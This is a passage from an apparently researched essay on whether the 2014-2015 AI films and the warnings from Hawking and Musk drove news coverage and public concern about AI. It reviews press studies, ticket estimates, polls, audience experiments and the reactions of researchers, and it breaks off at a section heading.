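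Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found 2,485 articles in five American papers from January 2009 to September 2018 and had trained coders read 399 of them. They sampled in proportion to each year's output, which suited a study of the decade but left only ten articles from 2014 and 24 from 2015, too few to detect the effect of a film. Over the whole period, only 15 of the sampled articles were mainly about science fiction and 34 were mainly about the threat from AI. Coverage of threats peaked in 2018. The newspapers discussed danger to human existence in vaguer terms than they used for lost jobs or privacy.

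Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, studied AI coverage in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo from January 2010 to May 2021. Their program sorted 3,098 articles into 14 groups by the words that often appeared together. The number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and kept rising until it peaked in 2018. They called the largest group, with 691 articles, "Robots in Culture", and its typical words include "fiction", "book" and "novel". Another 130 articles fell under entertainment, with words such as "film" and "trailer". The two groups together make up more than a quarter of the collection.

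Nguyen and Hekman's result shows that a count of "AI news" can include a lot of film and book coverage. They also found that before 2013 the press treated AI mostly as a research subject or a cultural idea, and that business, politics and other fields then became much more prominent within a year or so. Coverage was therefore spreading beyond culture in 2014 and 2015, whereas we would expect culture's share to have grown if the films had been driving it. Their study does not measure coverage of the warnings, because the four risks they searched for were biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation.

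Searching for the phrase "existential risk" is one way to count only the coverage about extinction. Nerlich did this in the Nexis news database and found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that combined the phrase with AI. Her text dates the upturn to around 2017, while her chart's caption puts it after 2018. By this measure, neither the films nor the warnings of 2014 and 2015 started a wave of coverage. But "existential risk" was a philosophers' term then. Musk spoke of an "existential threat" and Hawking of the end of the human race, so the search would miss reports that used only their words.

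### Coverage since 2015

News coverage of AI in 2014 and 2015 looks modest compared with later coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Press attention was already at a historic high before the release, and then it rose tenfold. No count covering 2014 or 2015 shows a similar jump, so the release of a product that people could use increased AI news far more than any of the four films can have.

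For *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025), a team from Clemson University and a South Carolina high school collected 22,230 articles that ten technology sites had filed under AI between 2006 and July 2024. The team identified breaks in the series in 2016 and at the release of ChatGPT, but none in 2014 or 2015. Part of the 2016 jump may come from sites opening AI sections, because the team could only collect a site's articles from the date its section opened.

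News coverage of AI has mostly been friendly to the industry. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, written for the Reuters Institute in Oxford, draws together research from several countries. In a British study from 2018, nearly 60% of articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A review of 30 published studies found mostly positive judgments and an emphasis on economics. Nielsen accepts that some reporters dwell on killer robots and extinction, but he thinks the technologists who see little else in the coverage are mistaken. The films therefore had limited room to shape the news, because most AI stories were, and still are, about business.

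Studies of AI in the news had paid little attention to its risks, according to a survey of earlier work in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). The follow-up, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), examines 12,385 articles about AI's negative impacts. The New York Times supplied 366 of these, or about 3%, and Forbes more than twice as many. The findings for 2014 and 2015 therefore call for caution, because The New York Times is the only source for those years in one of the studies above and a major source in most of the others. As late as August 2026, *Method, Mind, and Morality* described the large-scale study of talk about AI as a relatively small field, and its first example was still the paper by Fast and Horvitz.

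### A test by the week

Yearly counts of news stories cannot show whether the films or the warnings produced the coverage, because both fell in the same years. The 2014 count combines any stories prompted by *Transcendence*, the Hawking essay, four warnings from Musk and Hawking's BBC interview. The 2015 count combines those prompted by the open letter, three films, DeepMind's Atari paper and the weapons letter.

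Researchers have used shorter intervals for other events. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the months before and after a single date. Brookings' *Views of AI robots and automation based on internet search data* compared weekly Google searches by Americans from April 2017 to April 2018 with a calendar of events, including two fatal crashes of partly automated cars and Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress. The same method would suit the films, especially *Ex Machina*, because it reached American cinemas eleven weeks after British ones.

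Suppose someone counts the weekly stories about AI's dangers in British papers (B) and American papers (A). They leave out reviews and other film news, but keep any story about the dangers that uses a film as its news hook. They take the average for a few weeks before 21 January 2015, B₀ and A₀, and for a few weeks after it, B₁ and A₁. The effect of the British opening is then

(B₁ − B₀) − (A₁ − A₀).

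The open letter and Musk's gift were news in both countries, so the subtraction largely cancels out their effect. If amplification is right, the result should be above zero in January, and the American papers should show the same gain over the British in April. These gains should not be offset by equal dips a few weeks later. If the shared hook answer is right, both results should be close to zero, and the peaks should follow the warnings instead.

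The comparison would be imperfect because any early stories that American journalists wrote after the British opening would make the film's effect look smaller than it was, and *Avengers* would cut the April test short after about two weeks.

The test would also need a large collection of articles. Jones's sample averages about two articles a week across four newspapers. If articles appear at random at that rate, about one week in nineteen will have five or more, so a film would have to more than double the usual number for its effect to be noticeable. The American half of the test is feasible because Imbrie and colleagues had a collection of dated articles from 325 sources and published their code. Their collection includes no British papers, so someone would have to gather those articles.

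Search data can stand in for news counts and take less work to collect. Google Trends goes back to 2004, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes Google Trends figures on AI topics from 2010 onwards. Its notes on *Google Trends Data* warn that users may have to remove the long-term trend before analysing changes over time. But searches measure public curiosity, and someone who searches for "artificial intelligence" after seeing *Ex Machina* may only be interested in the film. None of the researchers named here has compared weekly news counts or searches with the release dates of the four films.

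Jones's list allows a crude version for *Transcendence*. The table covers the seven days from each event. For the film, that period starts with the first reviews on 16 April, two days before it opened in America.

| Seven days of 2014 | Event | All articles | Chosen by Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January – 1 February | Google buys DeepMind | 13 | 0 |
| 16–22 April | *Transcendence* reviews and American opening | 11 | 1 |
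| 1–7 May | Hawking essay in The Independent | 5 | 2 |
| 9–15 June | Chatbot said to pass the Turing test | 21 | 12 |
| 17–23 June | Musk on CNBC | 6 | 2 |
| 24–30 October | Musk at MIT | 8 | 4 |
| 2–8 December | Hawking on the BBC | 11 | 7 |
| Average week | | 6 | 2 |

The week of *Transcendence* and the week of Hawking's interview each produced 11 articles. In April, five of the headlines name the film, and the one article Jones chose is about buying friends and influence online. In December he chose seven, but that number overstates the coverage of Hawking's warning. Only two of the seven have headlines about a threat to humanity, and the rest cover subjects such as drones, income inequality and Google's new test for telling people from robots. Musk's remarks at MIT also led to two headlines in these papers. A single warning seems to have led to two or three articles, and a film with a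 major star to about six, nearly all of them about the film.

*Transcendence* may not be typical of the other films. It did badly at the box office, and critics liked *Ex Machina* much better. Jones's list ends on 31 December 2014, three weeks before *Ex Machina* opened in Britain.

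## What surveys and experiments show about film audiences

Counts of news stories leave out people who were worried by one of the films but never read an article about AI. If the films changed minds that way, they could have made the public readier to listen to Hawking and Musk. Whether that is plausible depends on how many people saw the films, when they saw them, and how much seeing a film can change opinions about a technology.

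### How many people saw the films

The website Box Office Mojo gives each film's combined gross for the United States and Canada. The American cinema owners' association put the average ticket price at $8.17 in 2014 and $8.43 in 2015. Dividing a film's gross by that year's average price gives a rough number of tickets sold, which for *Transcendence* is $23.0 million ÷ $8.17, or about 2.8 million.

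| Film | Gross, US and Canada | Average ticket price | Estimated tickets | Gross worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcendence* | $23.0 million | $8.17 | 2.8 million | About $100 million |
| *Chappie* | $31.6 million | $8.43 | 3.7 million | About $100 million |
| *Ex Machina* | $25.4 million | $8.43 | 3.0 million | Under $40 million |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | $459.0 million | $8.43 | 54.4 million | About $1.4 billion |

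Many people paid extra to see *Avengers* in 3D or on an IMAX screen, so it probably sold fewer than 54 million tickets. Some fans went twice, so the number of people who saw it in cinemas was lower still. The estimates also leave out everyone who watched later on disc, television or a streaming service. That matters most for *Ex Machina*, which won an Academy Award for its visual effects in February 2016, because most of its viewers may well have watched it at home.

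Even so, the release dates limit the effect the films can have had. *Avengers* accounts for about 85% of the tickets, and it reached American cinemas after every warning except the weapons letter. When Hawking spoke to the BBC in December 2014, only *Transcendence* had opened, and fewer than one person in a hundred in the United States and Canada had bought a ticket for it. *Chappie* raised the total to at most 6.5 million by the end of March 2015. Nearly everyone who heard the warnings on the news that winter had seen none of the four films.

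Filmgoers were more likely to have seen other films about robots than *Transcendence*, *Chappie* or *Ex Machina*. Disney's *Big Hero 6*, which features an inflatable robot nurse called Baymax that asks people how much pain they are in, opened in the United States two weeks after Musk's remarks at MIT. It took $222.5 million in the United States and Canada, or about 27 million tickets at the 2014 price. *Terminator Genisys* sold nearly 11 million tickets in the summer of 2015, more than *Transcendence*, *Chappie* and *Ex Machina* together.

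A large audience did not guarantee much discussion of AI. Of the five news stories that started from one film and went on to the warnings, three were about *Chappie* and one was about *Avengers*, which sold roughly fifteen times as many tickets as *Chappie*. Journalists seem to have chosen films that led easily to the subject. A film that few people saw could therefore have affected coverage, but a film needs viewers to affect public opinion.

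### What the polls asked

Nobody seems to have asked the public the same question about AI risk just before and just after one of these films opened. The Pew Research Center and *Smithsonian* magazine polled 1,001 American adults in February 2014, two months before *Transcendence* opened. In that poll, 65% said it would be a change for the worse if lifelike robots became the main caregivers for old and sick people, but the interviewers did not ask whether AI might endanger humanity.

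The European Commission did ask the same question twice, though it was about robots in general. In its Eurobarometer surveys of early 2012 and around the beginning of December 2014, about 27,000 people across the European Union said whether they had a positive or negative view of robots. The positive share fell from 70% to 64%. Three of the four films had not yet opened, so they cannot explain the drop. Hawking's BBC interview came during the second survey, but views could have changed at any time in the almost three years between the two, and many respondents probably had factory machines in mind.

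Around the beginning of April 2015, Monmouth University pollsters asked about 1,000 American adults how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Some 44% were very or somewhat worried. By then Musk and Hawking had given their warnings and *Chappie* was in cinemas, but *Ex Machina* and *Avengers* had not yet opened in the United States. Even if each of the 6.5 million tickets for *Transcendence* and *Chappie* had gone to a different person, and the film had made every one of them worried, they would make up only about 2% of the population. The rest of the 44% must have had other reasons, which may include older films.

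YouGov polled just over 2,000 adults in Britain for the British Science Association, in a survey usually dated 2015. About 36% thought AI posed a threat to humanity's long-term survival. CBS News and its programme *60 Minutes* asked Americans about AI in 2016, long after all four films had left cinemas.

None of these polls can show that the films changed anyone's mind. A single poll measures how worried people are at one time, and they may have been just as worried five years earlier. To measure a change, pollsters must ask comparable samples the same question on two dates. The change must also be larger than the margin of error on the difference between the two polls. That margin is about 4.4 percentage points for two polls of 1,000 people, compared with about 3 points either way for a single poll of that size.

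The United States and Canada had about 357 million inhabitants in 2015, so if nobody went twice, about 15% of them saw *Avengers* in a cinema. The film would have had to change the minds of almost three in ten of its viewers to move national opinion by 4.4 points. *Transcendence* could not have moved a poll by one point even if it had converted everybody who bought a ticket. Two ordinary polls would therefore have missed any realistic effect of the smaller films, and finding no change would not have been evidence that they had no effect.

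Recent polls find much more worry. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys, and negative views lead in all of them. In one, a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is 29 points higher than in Monmouth's 2015 poll, but the two polls came from different pollsters and used different wording, and most of Quinnipiac's respondents had used AI. Monmouth repeated its question in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and found 55% worried, a rise of 11 points over nearly eight years. By then the four films were old and ChatGPT was in the news every day.

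### Why viewers differ from other people

Researchers studying how films affect viewers often compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little. These comparisons suffer from self-selection because people who are already interested in AI, or already afraid of it, are more likely to see films about it.

Self-selection alone can produce a large gap between viewers and non-viewers. Suppose 30 of 100 people worry about AI. If a fifth of the worried people and a tenth of the others see a film, the audience consists of 6 worried people and 7 unworried ones. A survey of all 100 people would then show that about 46% of viewers worry about AI, against 28% of everyone else, even though the film changed nobody's mind. The problem is probably smallest for *Avengers*, because few people chose a superhero sequel out of interest in AI.

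Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, avoided part of this problem in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). As they explain on the politics site Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and gave them a list of hit science fiction films and series, asking which they had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which reminded them of killer robots just before they gave their opinion of real weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

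Across the whole sample, neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others, and more so if they had answered the film questions first. When people explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

The gap between heavy and light viewers may be due to self-selection. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to receive it. It suggests that films can influence a fan's judgment of a real technology when something brings them to mind. A news story that compares Hawking's prediction to *The Terminator* is that kind of reminder, and if Young and Carpenter are right, it would affect only a small group of enthusiasts. But the effect appeared only in a subgroup, where chance findings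 are more common, and it concerned weapons, not loss of control or extinction.

In a larger survey, reported in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) questioned 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020, chosen to match the population in age, education and gender. To prepare, they held focus groups of film students, computer science students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. The groups watched clips from films including *Terminator 2*, *2001*, *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *Her*, and discussed whether such events were a justified worry. The researchers used these discussions mainly to write the survey questions.

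Most respondents were optimistic about AI's effect on the future, and about a third were unsure. People who thought that films, television and games depict AI realistically were more likely to expect apocalyptic robots or artificial lovers than job losses or surveillance by AI. This fits the possibility that films change which dangers people think of (distortion) better than a general rise in fear.

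But the influence could run the other way. A person who already expects machines to rebel has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. Nader and colleagues compared categories of answers without adjusting for other differences between respondents, and they ran their survey five years after the last of the four films. They write that their results do not assume a simple effect of media on attitudes.

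Following the same people over time helps somewhat, because researchers can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues did this with a national online panel in 2020 (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). People who followed technology news became more supportive of AI. Science fiction viewing was related to a change in support only in combination with other habits, such as following the news or talking about technology. This suggests that each of the four films could have affected viewers differently depending on what they read and whom they talked to.

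Liking science fiction does not always go with fear, either. In a survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more of it were more likely to support developing a way to upload human minds to computers, the invention that goes wrong in *Transcendence*. Viewers may come to see a technology as possible and exciting even when the plot is a warning, or people who like the idea may seek out such films.

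Other recent work does not settle whether films shape opinions of AI. For *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, Negi, Negi and colleagues surveyed 151 students of computer science and the humanities at one Indian university. A survey like this cannot separate a film's influence from the tastes of those who watch it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, an American study from 2025, is a better guide to opinion. Its participants viewed AI science and scientists more negatively than science in general, and were most concerned about unintended consequences. These views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more people used AI. The study describes the concern about unintended consequences as consistent with the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but does not establish whether media exposure causes it.

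### What people remember from films

The only audience study here that focuses on one of the four films is a master's thesis from the University of South Africa. *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence* (Dorfling, 2020) compares *Chappie* with *I, Robot* (2004), in which robots try to enslave humanity. Dorfling posted a questionnaire for each film in online film discussion groups and asked people who had seen the film between 2010 and 2020 to respond. He received 55 complete responses for *Chappie*.

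| Statement about *Chappie* | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cared about one or more of the robots | 42 | 6 | 7 |
| It increased my understanding of AI and consciousness | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| I felt more positive about future AI after viewing it than before | 8 | 27 | 20 |
| It changed my opinion of whether conscious robots are possible | 4 | 20 | 31 |
| I have thought about it at least once when AI came up | 32 | 4 | 19 |

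Three-quarters of the viewers cared about the robot, as Blomkamp had wanted. Only four said the film had changed their view of what is possible, but 32 had thought of it when AI came up elsewhere. Dorfling concluded that viewers use such films as visual aids for ideas they have already formed from other sources. Newspapers rely on much the same habit when they illustrate a story about research with a still from a film.

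He also reported that 36% of the viewers felt less positive about AI after *Chappie*, but the questionnaire does not support this. Those 20 people disagreed with the statement that they felt *more* positive, and people whose opinion had not changed could also disagree with it. For the same reason, the questionnaire does not support his finding that the film affected attitudes straight after viewing and that the effect soon wore off. He asked people only once, perhaps years after they had seen the film, and did not measure their attitudes as they left the cinema.

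The sample is also very unrepresentative of the general public. Men made up 91% of it, and Dorfling classed 85% of the respondents as likely to be optimistic about technology, based on characteristics such as age and education. Forty of the 55 said they were optimistic about future AI, but the study had no comparison group of people who had never seen *Chappie*, so it is unclear whether the film contributed to their optimism.

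Films come up much less often when researchers do not mention them first. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people and weighted the sample to represent the British population. They asked those who had heard of AI to describe it in their own words, as they would to a friend, and 622 did. A quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots, but only 14 respondents referred to fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), perhaps partly because of its title, and the others who named a work mentioned *The Terminator*, *Star Trek*, *I, Robot* or *Star Wars*. Nobody named any of the four films, which had come out three or four years before the survey.

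Cave and colleagues then presented eight short predictions, four hopeful and four fearful. The one closest to the warnings was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than humans. Some 44% of respondents had heard this in the media or in conversation. It concerned 45% and excited 7%, while 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely. The question grouped news, films and conversation together, so the answers do not show which of them had spread the idea.

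The differences in who had heard the prediction are weak evidence of how people learned of it. Men knew it more often than women (48% against 39%), which Cave and colleagues suggest may be because science fiction has long been aimed at boys. People with more education and higher incomes also knew it more often. Tabloid newspapers have emphasised the prediction and printed many pictures of the Terminator, but if those pictures were the main reason people knew it, we might expect the opposite pattern. Better-educated people may have read more of everything, including Hawking.

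### Experiments

Experiments avoid self-selection by randomly assigning what people see. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, ran one with 176 American university students, using a newspaper article instead of a film. She edited an article about emotion-recognition software into four versions, of which one stressed the benefits, one stressed the dangers, one gave both and one gave neither. Afterwards she asked the students how they felt about AI, with questions like those in the Monmouth poll about harm to society and threats to human existence.

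The version with only dangers did not make students more worried, and the version with only benefits did not reassure them. The only significant result was that students who read about both felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggested that this version seemed more credible because it acknowledged fears that readers already had. That may be right, but she ran more than thirty statistical tests, and at the usual threshold we would expect one or two to look significant by chance. She also did not check whether students had read the article.

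Her open question is more relevant to the films. She asked the students what came to mind when they heard or read about AI. Many wrote about machines taking over the world, "robot apocalypse" or *The Terminator*, regardless of which version they had read. If those associations were already that firm, one more frightening story would have added little. The same could be true of a filmgoer in 2015 who had grown up with the *Terminator* films.

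Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment, run by several members of the same team, that used a picture from one of the four films. Participants read about AI either as a source of social progress or as a danger that its makers might not control. Some saw images of menacing science fiction machines, including Skynet and Ultron, and others saw friendly helper robots. Support for AI was lowest among those who read about the danger and saw menacing machines, and highest among those who read about progress and saw friendly ones. A picture of Ultron beside a warning may therefore strengthen the warning a little. But the researchers used several pictures, so the effect can't be attributed to Ultron alone, and looking at a still is different from watching the film.

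Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, came closest to testing the effect of a whole film. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. They excluded anyone who had seen or heard of either film. Both groups answered the same questions straight after the screening and again about two weeks later.

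The students who had watched the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a robot carer might do, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large two weeks later. They were not significantly more willing to use such a robot. But people with a clearer idea tended to feel that robots fitted their own values, and those people were more willing, so Appel and colleagues argue that the film had an indirect effect on willingness. That argument is weaker than the main comparison, because the experiment randomised who saw the film but not who felt that robots suited them.

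With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in willingness. The estimate was a rise of 0.16 of a point, with a margin of error from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. Appel and colleagues also caution that a film in which technology is the dangerous result of human arrogance might lead to more negative reactions. *Robot and Frank* is a gentle story about a friendship, with nothing resembling Ultron.

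Research on stories in general also bears on the Hawking essay. David Rapp and his colleagues found that people who read a story set in a fantasy world later used facts from it to answer questions about the real world, but less than people who had encountered the facts in an everyday setting. Readers seem to keep fantasy somewhat separate from what they believe about the real world. This slightly supports the essay's opening suggestion that a film like *Transcendence* tempts people to dismiss intelligent machines as fiction.

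Fiction can also change some attitudes without changing the ones that critics worry about. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reported three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical and even violent political action. The stories did not reduce trust in politics, although many people had assumed they would. So nobody can safely infer an audience's reaction from a plot, and the reaction to *Ex Machina*, whose director was on the machine's side, would be hard to guess.

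### The missing experiment

None of these researchers surveyed viewers before and after they watched one of the four films. A proper test would randomly assign people who had not seen the film to watch either it or a comparable film without AI. For *Chappie*, the obvious comparison is *District 9* (2009), which has the same director, city and leading actor but is about stranded aliens. Researchers would ask about AI several weeks before the screening, among questions on other subjects, because Young and Carpenter's results suggest that questions can prime people for what follows. They would ask again on the day of the screening and a month or two later.

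A simple comparison needs about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a small effect, conventionally defined as a fifth of a standard deviation. Appel and colleagues had fewer than 30 in each group, enough to have a good chance of detecting only an effect almost four times that size.

The questions would need to separate different kinds of concern. *Ex Machina* might make viewers both more afraid that a machine could deceive its makers and more inclined to give it rights, and the two effects could cancel out in a single question about whether AI is good or bad. Researchers could also test amplification directly by giving half of each group a report of Hawking's BBC interview after the screening. Comparing the four groups would show whether people who had just seen the film took the warning more seriously than those who had watched something else, or less seriously, as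 the Hawking essay implied they might.

Even a well-run experiment now could not fully show how the films affected audiences in 2015. In the studies above, researchers questioned people at least two or three years after the films came out. Fiction is most likely to influence people who have little other information about a subject, and most viewers in 2015 had never held a conversation with a capable machine. Viewers today would judge Ava and Ultron against the conversations they have had.

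## What researchers and campaigners said the films did

Nobody measured how the four films affected viewers, but scientists and campaigners in the AI debate had opinions about it, and some acted on them. They also had interests to protect. AI researchers worried about their field's reputation and funding, while campaigners wanted people to take the danger seriously. Their statements are good evidence of their own beliefs but much weaker evidence of what filmgoers thought. Most of these scientists and campaigners blamed or credited the press, Hawking, Musk or a book, and mentioned films only in passing.

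### A mild letter and its headlines

The people behind the open letter tried to keep it undramatic, and its strongest warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to it, wanted it to inform policymakers and the public without alarming them. Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that Tegmark had circulated it to find common ground between those who considered superintelligence a serious existential risk and a camp that included Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, who thought that one-sided reporting on the risks had "impugned" the field. Members of both camps signed, which they probably would not have done if the letter had taken a side.

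Murray Shanahan, the scientific adviser to *Ex Machina*, was an early signatory of the letter. He is among the first 70 or so names in CSER's notice, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The notice is dated 11 January, a day before the date usually given for the letter's release and ten days before the film opened in Britain.

Reporters were less restrained. Statt's story for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he put it decades away. The BBC News headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* hardly matches the story's first sentence, in which the signatories pledge to ensure that AI research benefits people. IFLScience, a popular science site, used a picture caption about acting now to prevent "the creation of terminators".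 The news agency AFP chose a sober headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), but the website Phys.org ran the story with a photograph of a humanoid robot called Roboy at a German trade fair.

Erik Sofge answered the CNET and BBC headlines within days, in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He accused reporters of lying to win readers. He said they read the letter, interviewed nobody who had worked on it, added old remarks by Hawking and Musk as if they were context, and wrote a headline that evoked "skeletal androids stomping human skulls underfoot". That image recalls the *Terminator* films, though Sofge names none of them.

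Sofge used films only as a comparison. The Future of Life Institute had held its conference in Puerto Rico without telling the press, so that researchers could speak freely. In a movie, he wrote, a monster would have attacked the conference, or the scientists would have left it begging the world to stop all AI research, and the two headlines would have suited the film. He blamed haste and the hunt for clicks, and didn't suggest that film-makers had taught reporters what to fear.

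Selman told Sofge that the letter was supposed to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software that digs too far into an applicant's data. He thought it worth studying how to stop a system from reaching its goal in a way nobody had anticipated, though he did not fear rebellious machines. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence.

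Sofge overstated his case by presenting the institute as in no hurry about superintelligence. After Musk announced his $10 million gift and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, Sofge partly admitted this, adding a note that said he had underplayed the institute's wish to act. The BBC was also right that the institute exists to prevent risks that could wipe out humanity. Selman spoke for one of the camps that signed, and a reporter who had called Tegmark or Tallinn instead might have written a headline much like the BBC's.

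The institute seems to have minded the coverage less than Krakovna did. Its announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), lists CNET, the BBC and Popular Science together as "sample media coverage" without saying which of them got the letter right. But in April, in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* (2015), Galef complained that readers of certain articles might think the leading minds in AI disagreed about whether safety deserved study. All three guests on the radio programme, which aired the day *Ex Machina* opened in the United States, stressed how much they agreed, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called the reported disagreements overblown. The film's release may have got them the airtime, but they used it to make the subject sound less dramatic.

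In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark complained about pictures of evil-looking armed robots. In 2021, a group that included BBC researchers launched Better Images of AI, a free picture library for editors, to replace such images.

### The complaint from AI researchers

Etzioni had made his case against the alarm a week after Hawking's BBC interview. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the main passages. He argued that the popular dystopian picture confuses intelligence with autonomy. A calculator does sums better than any person but never starts a calculation for purposes of its own, and he thought it equally mistaken to expect that of AI. He traced the confusion to people's fear of becoming irrelevant. He also noted that 2014 software could not pass a science test for fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old. He warned that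 if unjustified fear led people to constrain AI, they could lose advances that would save lives.

The comparison with a calculator is the weakest part of Etzioni's argument. Hawking addressed the same point the following October, in reply to someone else. Citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he wrote that a designed machine can have any goal, but that an extremely intelligent one will probably try to survive and gather resources, because both help it reach its goal. On this argument, a machine whose only goals came from people could still be dangerous. Etzioni was right about the software of 2014, but his point was soon out of date. In 2019 Aristo, a program from his own institute, answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science exam.

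His institute is also the only organisation here whose founding a reporter linked to films. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an October 2016 interview with Etzioni, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen formed it in 2014 to work on AI's benefits and to counter messages from Hollywood, and even from other researchers, that AI could threaten humanity. This account probably explains the founding with arguments that came later. Allen had hired Etzioni to run the institute in 2013, before *Transcendence* opened and before Hawking or Musk had warned the public, so if Allen had Hollywood in mind, he was thinking of older films.

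Etzioni's criticism grew harsher as the warnings went on. He told Inverse that Musk was "irresponsible" and "disingenuous", and that asking him about Musk's remarks was like waving a red cloth at a bull. In a 2017 lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, he quoted a Newsweek headline that AI could wipe us out and responded with jokes from two other researchers. The Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng had compared efforts to stop AI from turning evil with disrupting the space programme for fear of overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that anyone worried about the Terminator should just close the door.

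Brooks's joke works only against the film. A closed door may stop a clumsy robot, but not software that copies itself from one server to another, which is closer to what Hawking and his co-authors feared. Their essay had suggested, without giving examples, that films tempt people to dismiss intelligent machines as fiction. Brooks, an AI expert, did something close to this in public, using a film from 1984.

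David Glance, reviewing *Ex Machina* for The Conversation in the spring of 2015, came closest to saying that films and warnings had together misled the public. He called the film's plot a cliché that famous people had made respectable, and complained that the press had preferred "killer robots" to the cautious research document that accompanied the open letter. He was scathing about the Future of Life Institute, and took its stated aim of reducing existential risks for a pitch for research funding with "the trappings of a semi-religious cult". He found its document more understated, and quoted the line about "overall scepticism" towards an intelligence explosion. But the document was quoting the panel of AI researchers that had met at Asilomar in 2009, which also thought more research would be valuable, so the line shows less about the institute's own opinion than Glance implied.

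Glance also doubted that *Ex Machina* is about AI at all. He saw it as a story about a man who wants a perfect, submissive woman and a woman who fights back, much like *The Stepford Wives*, the horror film in which a town's husbands replace their wives with machines. He added that Ava's biggest practical problem would have been her battery. If he read the film correctly, viewers could have enjoyed it without forming any opinion of AI research, which would make it hard to blame for much.

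Faculty at the University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence mostly rejected the idea of an existential threat, but 7 of the 11 who answered its survey still thought it worthwhile to study how to minimise AI's negative effects. The institute's staff advised readers to take such issues seriously and to dismiss the more sensational headlines, which was roughly the position the open letter was meant to convey.

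### The Luddite award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for new technology, gave a satirical Luddite Award each year, named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) published ten nominees and invited the public to vote. The unranked list began with "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse". It had a separate entry for people who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Other nominees included the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels, and the state of Wyoming, for outlawing citizen science.

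ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that the alarmists had won with 27% of the vote. It did not give the number of votes, so the result shows little about public opinion. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that Musk and Hawking were pioneers and not personally Luddites, but complained that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" spook policymakers and the public, and so erode support for developing and adopting AI. He found Musk's remark about summoning the demon especially unhelpful, because few people invested more in AI research than Musk did.

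Atkinson's best argument is that a vivid fear can do damage even if the person who voices it has a careful case. But investment in AI has grown enormously since 2016, so the loss of support he predicted has not appeared in funding. Investment might have grown faster without the warnings, though nobody has shown that. Atkinson used "sci-fi" to belittle the warnings and didn't claim that any film had caused them. The award was for 2015, but Musk made the demon remark in October 2014 and Hawking spoke to the BBC that December. In 2015 the two men mostly signed letters, and Musk also paid for research.

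*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post for the Association for Computing Machinery's *Ubiquity*, called the awards "dumb". It recalled that the main winners for 2014 had been the American states that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to the public. So within a year of defending Musk's company against the Luddites, the foundation was counting Musk as an ally of the Luddites.

### Hawking and "The Terminator Conversation"

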